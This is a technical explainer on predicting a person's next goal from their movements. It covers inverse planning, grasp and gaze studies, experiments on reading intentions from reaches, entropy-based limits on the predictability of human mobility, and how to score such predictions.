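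To calculate the likelihoods from a map, the friend compares her path with the best plan for both goals. Let *g* stand for any state in which goal *i* is complete. The lowest cost of completing *i* and then *j*, starting from state *s*, is

C(*s*, *i*, *j*) = min over *g* of [C(*s*, *g*) + C(*g*, *j*)]

and the detour score becomes

**detour(*i*, *j*) = L + C(*x*, *i*, *j*) − C(*s*₀, *i*, *j*)**

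with L, *x* and *s*₀ as before. If there is only one state in which goal *i* is complete, C(*g*, *j*) appears in both of the last two terms and cancels. The score is then the same for every next goal, so the path carries no information about *j*, however far ahead she plans. At the station there are two such states, one with her bicycle on each side of the tracks. The path can be informative whenever she can complete her current goal in different ways that leave her better or worse placed for the next one.

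Scoring pairs of goals can also correct mistakes about the current goal. Suppose the east rack is 100 metres farther from her than the west rack but 200 metres closer to the office. If the friend considers only the café, going to the east rack looks like a 100-metre detour, which multiplies the café's likelihood by 0.37 at β = 1. If the friend scores the café and office as a pair, going to the east rack makes the whole trip 100 metres shorter, so the pair's likelihood isn't reduced.

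### When the simpler formula is good enough

With *N* possible goals, there are up to *N*² pairs of current and next goals. That is up to 576 pairs for the 24 destinations in the pedestrian study by Doering and colleagues, and up to 2.56 million for the 1,600 map cells in Predestination. On a map, the observer can calculate the distances between places once and add them together as needed, but in a task such as cooking, each pair may need its own plan. The observer can save work by ignoring pairs that are very unlikely under T, or by using Sequential Inverse Plan Search with a pair of goals in each guess.

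Often the extra work isn't worth it. If the woman won't decide where to go next until she has had her coffee, her route can't depend on that decision. The same is true if she plans only as far as the café, as may happen with the short-sighted planners that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model.

The simpler formula is also nearly right when the choice of route has little effect on the rest of the trip. If the wrong rack adds only 10 metres, seeing her head for the east rack raises the office's probability from 0.6 to just 0.62 at β = 1. If both the office and her home were to the east, she would prefer the east rack either way. Even when the pairs do change the probabilities, the most likely next goal may stay the same, as it does in the table, where it is still home.

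### A trait that affects both

An agent's path can help predict its next goal even if the agent never plans ahead. Suppose a new neighbour is walking to the café, and the friend thinks there is a 0.5 chance that he dislikes crowds. People who dislike crowds take the quiet back street with probability 0.9, and others take it with probability 0.3. After the café, people who dislike crowds go to the street market with probability 0.1, and others with probability 0.6. Anyone who doesn't go to the market goes home.

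Before the walk, the probability that the neighbour's next goal is the market is 0.35. If he takes the back street, the probability that he dislikes crowds rises to 0.75, and the probability that he will go to the market next falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.225. His choice of the back street is evidence about what sort of person he is, and so about what he will do later, even if it brings him no closer to his home.

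The remedy is to infer the agent's type along with the current goal, and to use a separate transition model for each type *k*:

**P(next = *j* | path) = Σₖ Σᵢ P(type = *k*, current = *i* | path) × Tₖ(*j* | *i*)**

This assumes that the path adds no information about the next goal once the friend knows the neighbour's type and current goal. Inferring the type and current goal takes less computation than inferring pairs of goals, since three types and 24 goals make only 72 combinations. The friend can also use what he learns about the neighbour's type on later walks.

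Baker and colleagues sketch a similar idea. In their more general account of how people understand actions, an agent has preferences that last across situations and produce new goals in each one. They didn't implement or test this part.

A temporary circumstance can have the same effect as a trait. On a rainy day, the woman may take the covered arcade to the café and then go straight home. Here the friend can simply look at the weather and use a transition model for rainy days.

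He could tell planning ahead from a lasting trait by watching what happens when the layout changes. If the woman chose the east rack because of the office, she should switch to the west rack once the office moves west. The neighbour should keep taking the back street wherever the market is.

### Grasps that depend on what comes next

Much of the evidence that people plan past their current goal comes from watching them pick things up, where the current goal is to grasp an object and the next is to do something with it. *Choosing Actions* (Rosenbaum, Chapman and colleagues, 2013) reviews this work, which began when Rosenbaum watched a waiter fill glasses that had been standing upside down. The waiter grasped each glass awkwardly, with his thumb pointing down, so that his thumb would point up when he poured.

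In the first laboratory test, students picked up a horizontal wooden rod with the right hand and stood one end on a target. They consistently took it overhand when one end had to go down and underhand when the other did. In both cases, the grip let them finish with the thumb up. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this the end-state comfort effect. Someone who saw only the grip could have predicted which end the student would put down.

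The effect depends on how much control the second action needs. In another task, people turned a disk to a given position. Only half of them chose a grip that would be comfortable at the end when a bolt stopped the disk in the right place, but a much larger proportion did when they had to stop it themselves. Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that people may care less about comfort than about good control at the end. The grip is therefore better evidence about the next action when that action needs care.

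Competing demands can also weaken the clue. In *Anticipating different grips reduces bimanual end-state comfort*, people lifted an object over an obstacle or passed it underneath. Those using only their right hand to lift an object over took it from the top, the comfortable choice for that path, in 88% of trials. This fell to 77% when the left hand had to pass a second object underneath at the same time.

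Where people hold an object can also indicate where they plan to move it. In one experiment, people held a toilet plunger lower when they were about to put it on a higher shelf. But when they moved it back, they gripped it close to where they had held it before, even if they had stepped on or off a stool in between and had to reach quite differently. An observer who assumed that they chose this second grip for the coming move would have been wrong, because they were repeating the earlier grip out of habit.

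One study in the review is closer to the friend's problem, because people had to walk up to a table before moving a plunger to the left or right. When they had to move it a long way, they adjusted their steps so that they tended to arrive standing on the foot opposite to the direction of the move, which let them rock towards the target. For short moves they had no preference for either foot, so their steps gave no clue to the direction of the move.

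According to Rosenbaum and colleagues, some toddlers choose grips with the next action in mind at about 18 months, but children don't do it as well as adults until they are nine or ten. In all these tasks, the experimenter had told people what to do next, so the results show that people can prepare for a next goal they already have, but not how often they have one in ordinary life.

### Looking at what they will need later

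An observer who can see a person's eyes has another source of evidence. In a look-ahead fixation, a person glances at an object they will use later, then looks elsewhere before reaching for it. For *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior*, Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of people putting up a tent. The 18 people with good enough recordings made 739 look-ahead fixations, between 5 and 105 each.

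About 35% of these glances came within 10 seconds of the person reaching for the object, and 75% within 100 seconds. The longest gap was nearly 15 minutes. Three-quarters of these glances were at objects the person used within the next five steps of the task. On average, 47% of a person's glances were at something needed for the current step, so they gave no direct information about the next one.

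These figures don't show how well a glance predicts the next step. The researchers counted a glance only if the person later handled the object, and people eventually use nearly everything in a tent kit. Some of the glances may also have been accidental, since the most common target was the guy ropes, which were long and bright yellow. To use glances for prediction, an observer would need to know how often people look at something they don't use next.

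In *Just-in-time*, Keshava, Nosrat Nezami and colleagues (2024) found that people looked ahead much less in a task with no familiar order. In virtual reality, people sorted 16 objects on a large shelf by colour, shape or both. The analysis covered 12,403 moves by 48 people. When they grasped an object, 68% of fixations were on it. Shortly before they finished moving it, only about 10% were on the object they would move next. The researchers conclude that people mostly looked for the next object when they needed it, instead of planning a long sequence and remembering it.

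Still, 10% is a lot for one object, since all the objects and shelves not involved in the previous, current or next move drew only about 20% combined. A glance away from the current move can therefore be useful evidence of the next one, even if it comes late. This is true whether the person had already chosen the object or chose it because they happened to look at it.

### Can people read a later intention from a movement?

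Even when a movement contains information about the next goal, an observer may not be able to use it. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) tested separately whether the information was present and whether observers could use it. They recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle to either drink or pour from it, and measured 16 features of each reach, such as the height of the wrist. Using these features, a statistical classifier correctly identified the intention for 92.3% of movements.

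The researchers then showed other people videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. The score was the chance that an observer would rate a random "pour" video as more likely to lead to pouring than a random "drink" video, so guessing would score 0.5. For the 100 movements most typical of their intention, 18 observers scored 0.608. The researchers had chosen those 100 from a set of 256, and 17 new observers who saw the full set scored 0.531, which could have been chance.

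In a third experiment, the researchers used a model of the first observers' choices to pick the 100 movements that people should find easiest to read. A new group identified 67.7% of them correctly. People can therefore read some reaches, but because these were chosen to be easy, the result is weak evidence about an average one. Observers in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* did slightly better, identifying 74% of reaches to drink and 73% of reaches to pour.

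Other studies have found no such ability. Cavallo and colleagues cite an experiment by Naish and colleagues in which observers couldn't tell whether someone was reaching for an object to eat it or to put it elsewhere. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021) used a more natural scene, with 64 videos that each showed the whole upper body of one of four actors sitting at a table and reaching for a cup to drink from it or move it. The actors wore hats that hid their eyes.

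In the first experiment, 30 people had a median accuracy of 50.8%. This barely passed a standard statistical test, but a second analysis gave only weak evidence that they did better than chance. The researchers then preregistered and ran an online version with 50 more people. Average accuracy was 46.9%, and the data were about 25 times as likely if people could not beat chance as if they could.

This second group did worse than chance by more than three standard errors. People may have relied on a shared idea of what reaching for a drink looks like, one that was wrong for these actors. Rutkowska and colleagues didn't measure the movements, so they couldn't tell whether the videos lacked the information or people failed to use it.

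The results may also depend on the choice of actors, since *Doing It Your Way* found that some people's styles of movement make their intentions harder to read than others'. An observer who knows how a particular person usually reaches for a bottle may predict that person's next goal better than these experiments suggest, because he can use likelihoods for that person.

Suppose an observer puts the probability at 0.6 that a person reaching for a bottle will pour from it, and then the reach looks like one made in order to pour. If the observer reads such movements correctly 67.7% of the time, whatever the person intends, the probability rises to 0.76. With the classifier's accuracy of 92.3%, it would rise to 0.95. If the observer is only guessing, it should stay at 0.6, as it would if the observer assumed that the movement and the next goal were independent given the current goal.

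## How accurate a next-goal prediction can be

An observer who could always tell an agent's current goal from its movements would still get some next goals wrong. Even if the friend always knew whether the woman was going to the café, the library or the gym, he couldn't be sure whether she would go to the office or home after her coffee.

### Two sources of uncertainty

In the original town example, the friend gives home a 0.695 probability of being the next goal. If his probabilities are accurate, always guessing home on walks like this one will be right 69.5% of the time.

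If somebody told him her current goal each time, he would guess the office after the café and home after the other two.

| Current goal | Probability | Best guess | Chance it is right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.45 | Office | 0.6 | 0.270 |
| Library | 0.35 | Home | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| Gym | 0.20 | Home | 1 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1 | | | **0.785** |

He would then be right 78.5% of the time, so better goal recognition can add at most 9 percentage points. The whole gain comes from walks to the café. On 45% of all walks, he would guess the office instead of home, which would raise his chance of being right from 0.4 to 0.6.

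The remaining 21.5% of guesses go wrong because he doesn't know what she will do after her current goal, and no improvement in inverse planning can correct them. To correct them, he would need other information, such as whether she has a meeting that afternoon.

In general,

accuracy without knowing the current goal = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(current = *i* | path) × T(*j* | *i*)

accuracy knowing the current goal = Σᵢ P(current = *i* | path) × maxⱼ T(*j* | *i*)

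The difference is zero if the observer would make the same guess whatever the current goal. It is large if each current goal reliably leads to a different next goal. If the woman always went from the café to the office, from the library home, and from the gym to the shops, knowing her current goal would raise the observer's accuracy from 45% to 100%. Both accuracies are worth calculating before building a better goal recogniser.

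### What more watching can add

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, in bits. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

The woman's next goal has an entropy of 0.89 bits. If the friend knew her current goal, the entropy would be 0.97 bits if it were the café, 0.47 if it were the library and 0 if it were the gym, for a probability-weighted average of 0.60. Watching the rest of her walk can therefore reduce the entropy by at most 0.29 bits on average.

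This is an example of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let I(*A*; *B*) be the average reduction in uncertainty about *B* from learning *A*. If the path provides evidence about the next goal only through the current one, then

**I(path; next) ≤ I(current; next)**

The best guess based on the path also can't be right more often than the best guess based on the current goal itself. This limit doesn't apply when conditional independence fails, as it did with the bicycle racks.

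### Which errors matter most

So far we have assumed that the friend's probabilities are right. To see what happens when they are wrong, we need to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. A common measure is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one set into the other. We write D for the largest distance between any two rows of T. In the town example, D is 0.6, the distance between the rows for the café and the gym.

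Applying T to the posterior shrinks any error in it, so the error in the prediction is at most D times the error in the posterior. Suppose the friend mistakenly moves 0.10 of probability from the gym to the café. His probability for the office rises from 0.305 to 0.365, an error of 0.06. If he instead moves 0.10 from the library to the gym, the error is only 0.01, because those two places lead to almost the same next goals.

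An error in T may not shrink at all. Suppose the friend is certain that the woman is going to the café but thinks she goes to the office afterwards with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6. His prediction is then off by the full 0.2. If he gives the café a probability of 0.45, it is off by 0.09. Both kinds of error together satisfy

**error in prediction ≤ D × error in posterior + Σᵢ P(current = *i* | path) × error in row *i* of T**

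where P(current = *i* | path) is the friend's own posterior, mistakes included. As she gets closer to the café, his posterior usually improves and the first term shrinks. The second term doesn't, so by the end of the walk nearly all the remaining error comes from T. If he estimated the 0.6 from ten past departures, it will typically be off by about 0.15. To improve it, he needs records of more departures, and a longer look at this walk won't help.

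### Several goals ahead

The friend can predict the goal after next by applying T twice:

P(goal after next = *j* | path) = Σᵢ Σₖ P(current = *i* | path) × T(*k* | *i*) × T(*j* | *k*)

An observer can apply the transition model again to predict each further goal, but the agent's current walk matters less to each prediction. Suppose a courier delivers parcels to two villages, and each parcel has a 0.8 probability of being for the same village as the last. An observer knows which village the courier is driving to now.

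| Deliveries ahead | Probability of the same village |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.503 |

Here D is 0.6, and each delivery multiplies the advantage over an even guess by 0.6. By the tenth delivery, the observer would predict almost as well without having seen the van. Mathematicians call this mixing, which means that the chain's starting point affects the forecast less over time and the forecast approaches the long-run frequency of each goal.

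Errors in the posterior fade in the same way, but errors in T can grow. Suppose the observer correctly estimates what follows a delivery to the second village, but thinks a delivery to the first village is followed by another one there with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.8. When the courier is driving to the first village, the forecast for the next delivery is off by 0.10. For a delivery far in the future, it is off by 0.17, because the observer expects two-thirds of all parcels to go to the first village when only half do.

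In some chains, the current state helps predict the state any number of steps later. For example, if a man only ever goes from home to work and back, D is 1, and we can work out from his current location where he will be after any number of trips. Most people fall between this extreme and the one where the current location doesn't help predict the next.

### An upper limit from entropy

We could calculate the best possible accuracy in the town example because we knew T. Nobody knows the true T for a real person, but researchers have tried to estimate the limit from the entropy of people's movements. Song and colleagues developed the method in 2010, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field. *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* (Smith, Wieser and colleagues, 2014) explains the method step by step.

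Let π be the probability of a person's most likely next place, and let *N* be the number of places the person visits. The other places share the remaining 1 − π. For a given π, the entropy H is highest when they share it equally, so

H ≤ −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂[(1 − π) / (*N* − 1)]

A person who is hard to predict has a high entropy H, which is possible only if the prediction accuracy π is fairly low. Researchers estimate H from the person's record, treat the two sides of the inequality as equal, and solve for π. The result is an upper limit on the accuracy of any prediction method.

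The limit can be higher than the best possible accuracy. In the town example, there are two possible next goals, and the average entropy is 0.60 bits once the friend knows her current goal. The formula gives a limit of 85%, but the best possible accuracy, as we saw, is 78.5%. The formula uses only the average entropy, as if every prediction were equally hard, but her next goal is certain when she is at the gym and nearly a coin toss when she is at the café.

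To estimate the entropy H, researchers use a technique from file compression. At each point in the record, a program finds the shortest sequence of places starting at that point that hasn't occurred earlier. If these sequences are long, the person often repeats patterns, so the entropy is low.

Song and colleagues applied this to 45,000 mobile phones and found a limit of about 93% for most people. That does not necessarily mean we could nearly always know where somebody will go next.

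### Staying put

Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) argue in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* that the 93% figure measures how well a person's location in the next hour can be predicted, rather than where they will go next. Song and colleagues divided time into hours and space into the areas around phone masts, about 3 square kilometres on average. A person asleep at home at 2 a.m. will almost certainly be there at 3 a.m., and each such hour counts as a prediction.

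Ikanovic and Mollgaard used location data from 604 participants in the Copenhagen Networks Study, who were mostly university students. With similar hours and areas, they found an upper limit of 95.5% on how accurately a person's location could be predicted. But guessing that people would stay where they were was right 88.3% of the time.

They then removed the time people spent waiting in one place by listing each person's places in order, with one entry per visit. Each place was a group of points where people had stood still for about 15 minutes. The task became predicting the next *different* place, which is much closer to predicting the next goal. The limit fell to 71.1%, and a first-order Markov chain was right 39.8% of the time.

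Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, made the same comparison with 454 participants and got very similar results. The participants came from the same study, so this isn't independent confirmation.

| What the method predicts | Always guess "stay put" | First-order chain | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-metre cell in the next 15 minutes | About 70% | About 70% | About 95% |
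| Next different place | Not possible | About 40% | About 68% |

The first-order chain had learned that people usually stay where they are, so in the first task it made almost the same predictions as "stay put" and did no better. Across participants, the two methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.993.

This also explains why the limit depends on the time step. Suppose somebody changes place once an hour on average. A method that always predicts no change is right 98.3% of the time if it makes a prediction every minute, and 99.97% if it makes one every second. Larger areas also raise the limit, since a person can walk for longer without leaving one. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (2020) reports that the limit for website visits also rises as the time step gets shorter.

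A published limit on accuracy means little without the units of place and time it applies to. The review by Xu and colleagues describes a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire in which a first-order chain came within about 7% of the upper limit. According to Cuttone and colleagues, the task in that study was to predict the county where a person would end the day, which for most people is probably the county where they live. In Copenhagen, the chain reached only a little over half of the upper limit.

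Large upheavals may barely affect the limit on prediction accuracy. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the population of Port-au-Prince fell by 23% within 19 days. Yet according to the same review, the limit for individuals remained around 80%, slightly higher than before. An average over many days can be high even if nobody could have predicted the day a family left.

New places also limit a transition model's accuracy. Cuttone and colleagues found that 20–25% of moves were to places the person hadn't visited before in the record. A model that can predict only previously visited places can therefore be right about at most 75–80% of moves.

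### How firm are the limits?

Several researchers have argued that the calculated limits are too high. The formula allows a person to go from any place to any other in one step, which is impossible when the step is ten minutes and the places are an hour apart. Smith and colleagues replaced *N* with the number of places a person could reach in one step. For each starting place, they counted the places the person had gone to next, and they used the largest count to avoid setting the limit too low. Even that count may be too small if the record is short. With fewer alternatives, the same entropy gives a lower π. For squares of about 100 metres, the change reduced the limit by 11–24%.

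The estimated limit can also be too low, in which case a prediction method could exceed it. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the compression estimate approaches the true entropy very slowly. The estimate is usually too high when the record is short or the person visits many places, and overestimating entropy lowers the limit. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) adds a more basic objection, that the inequality behind the formula requires known probabilities, which researchers don't have for people's movements.

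The newest estimates instead use the Bayes error rate, which is the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve with given information. One way to estimate it is to find past cases with similar histories and see how often they led to different next places. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, compared such estimates with the entropy limit using check-ins from New York and Tokyo. They made the task harder in stages by randomising up to 90% of the data, and at each stage recorded the accuracy of the best of three prediction models. On average, the entropy limit differed from this accuracy by 44 percentage points, while the closest Bayes-error estimate differed by about 1 point.

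The best model was right only 38% of the time in both cities before any randomising, which is close to the estimated limit. That estimate can't be the limit on how predictable these people are, because the paper gives 61% and 63% as the best accuracies on the original versions of the tasks. It is closer to a limit on what anyone could predict from the short histories and features that the model used.

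The limit on accuracy depends on what the observer knows, so no single number describes how predictable a person is. When Xu and colleagues gave a model the time and the type of each place, its accuracy rose from 36% to about 40% in New York, and by up to 5 points in Tokyo.

### Scoring the probabilities

An observer can test his predictions by counting how many are correct, but this ignores how confident he was. If one friend gives home a probability of 0.695 and another gives it 0.95, both guess home, so they have the same accuracy.

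The log score distinguishes the two friends' predictions. It is −log₂ of the probability the observer gave to the goal that came next, and lower is better. If home really comes next 69.5% of the time, the first friend averages 0.89 bits and the second averages 1.37, because the second friend's score is much worse when the office comes next. Stating the true probabilities gives the best average score in the long run. If a goal the observer gave zero probability comes next, the score is infinite, which is another reason to reserve some probability for unseen goals.

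The friend's predictions are well calibrated if, of the next goals he gave a probability of about 0.7, about 70% came next. Checking this takes a fair number of such predictions, since with only 20 the observed share will typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

Good calibration alone isn't enough. If the woman goes home after 70% of her goals, a friend who says "70% home" every time is perfectly calibrated, even if he never looks at where she is. The log score also rewards him for varying his probabilities when he has good reason to.

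### Breaking the score down

Reporting accuracy at several points along the path shows changes that a single average can hide. Doering and colleagues did this for the current goal at every tenth of the path. Their Bayesian baseline was still improving at the end, when it reached 93.1% for familiar pedestrians. A similar curve for the *next* goal would level off much earlier, at the limit set by T. If it is flat by the halfway point, a better recogniser won't help during the second half. The observer can draw these curves only after the trip ends, because the fraction completed isn't known until then.

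Familiar and new next goals also need separate scores, because overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to predict new ones. Suppose a quarter of a person's next goals are new. A model that correctly predicts 50% of the familiar goals and none of the new ones has the same overall accuracy, 37.5%, as one that correctly predicts 45% of the familiar goals and 15% of the new ones.

Doering and colleagues also tested their network on pedestrians with combinations of false beliefs that never occurred in training. For familiar pedestrians at the halfway point, its accuracy was 36.3% with the old combinations and 34.4% with the new ones. This small drop suggests that the network hadn't just memorised the combinations.

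Every score also needs a baseline, and the simplest is to always guess the person's most frequent goal. In Copenhagen, this guess was right about 30% of the time for the next place, so knowing the current place added only about 10 percentage points. Cuttone and colleagues updated both methods after each move and tested them on the following one, so neither could use future data. In the town example, always guessing home is right 69.5% of the time, so a friend who is right 70% of the time has learned almost nothing from the walk.

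### Scoring the moments when goals change

Testing a model at every time step gives the most misleading scores. Yin and colleagues, for example, use their goal-switching matrix to forecast a target's position over the next few steps. This is a sensible test for a robot that has to avoid a collision, but the goal doesn't change during most of those steps.

Suppose an agent changes its goal on 5% of steps. One method always predicts that the goal will stay the same. Another looks for signs of a change. It correctly predicts both the change and the new goal for 60% of changes, but wrongly predicts a change on 5% of the steps where the goal stays the same.

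| Method | Steps with no change | Steps with a change | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the same goal | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Look for changes | 95% | 60% | 93.25% |

The first method is more accurate over all steps, even though it has never predicted a new goal, so overall accuracy is a misleading basis for choosing between the two methods for next-goal prediction.

The log score has a similar weakness if the observer averages it over time steps. It splits into two parts:

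score per step = score for *whether* the goal changes + P(change) × score for *which* goal comes next

If an agent has a 5% chance of changing goals at each step and gives no warning, the best possible score for predicting whether it will change is 0.29 bits per step. Suppose there are ten other goals and the observer considers them equally likely. The observer's score for predicting the new goal is then 3.32 bits per change, which adds only 0.17 bits to the average step. If the agent always followed the same order and the observer learned T perfectly, the average would improve from 0.45 to 0.29 bits per step, and the score for predicting the new goal would fall from 3.32 bits to 0.

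The observer should therefore report the two parts separately. The first measures how well he predicts when the woman will leave the café. The second measures how well he predicts where she will go, and he should calculate it only from the occasions when she leaves.
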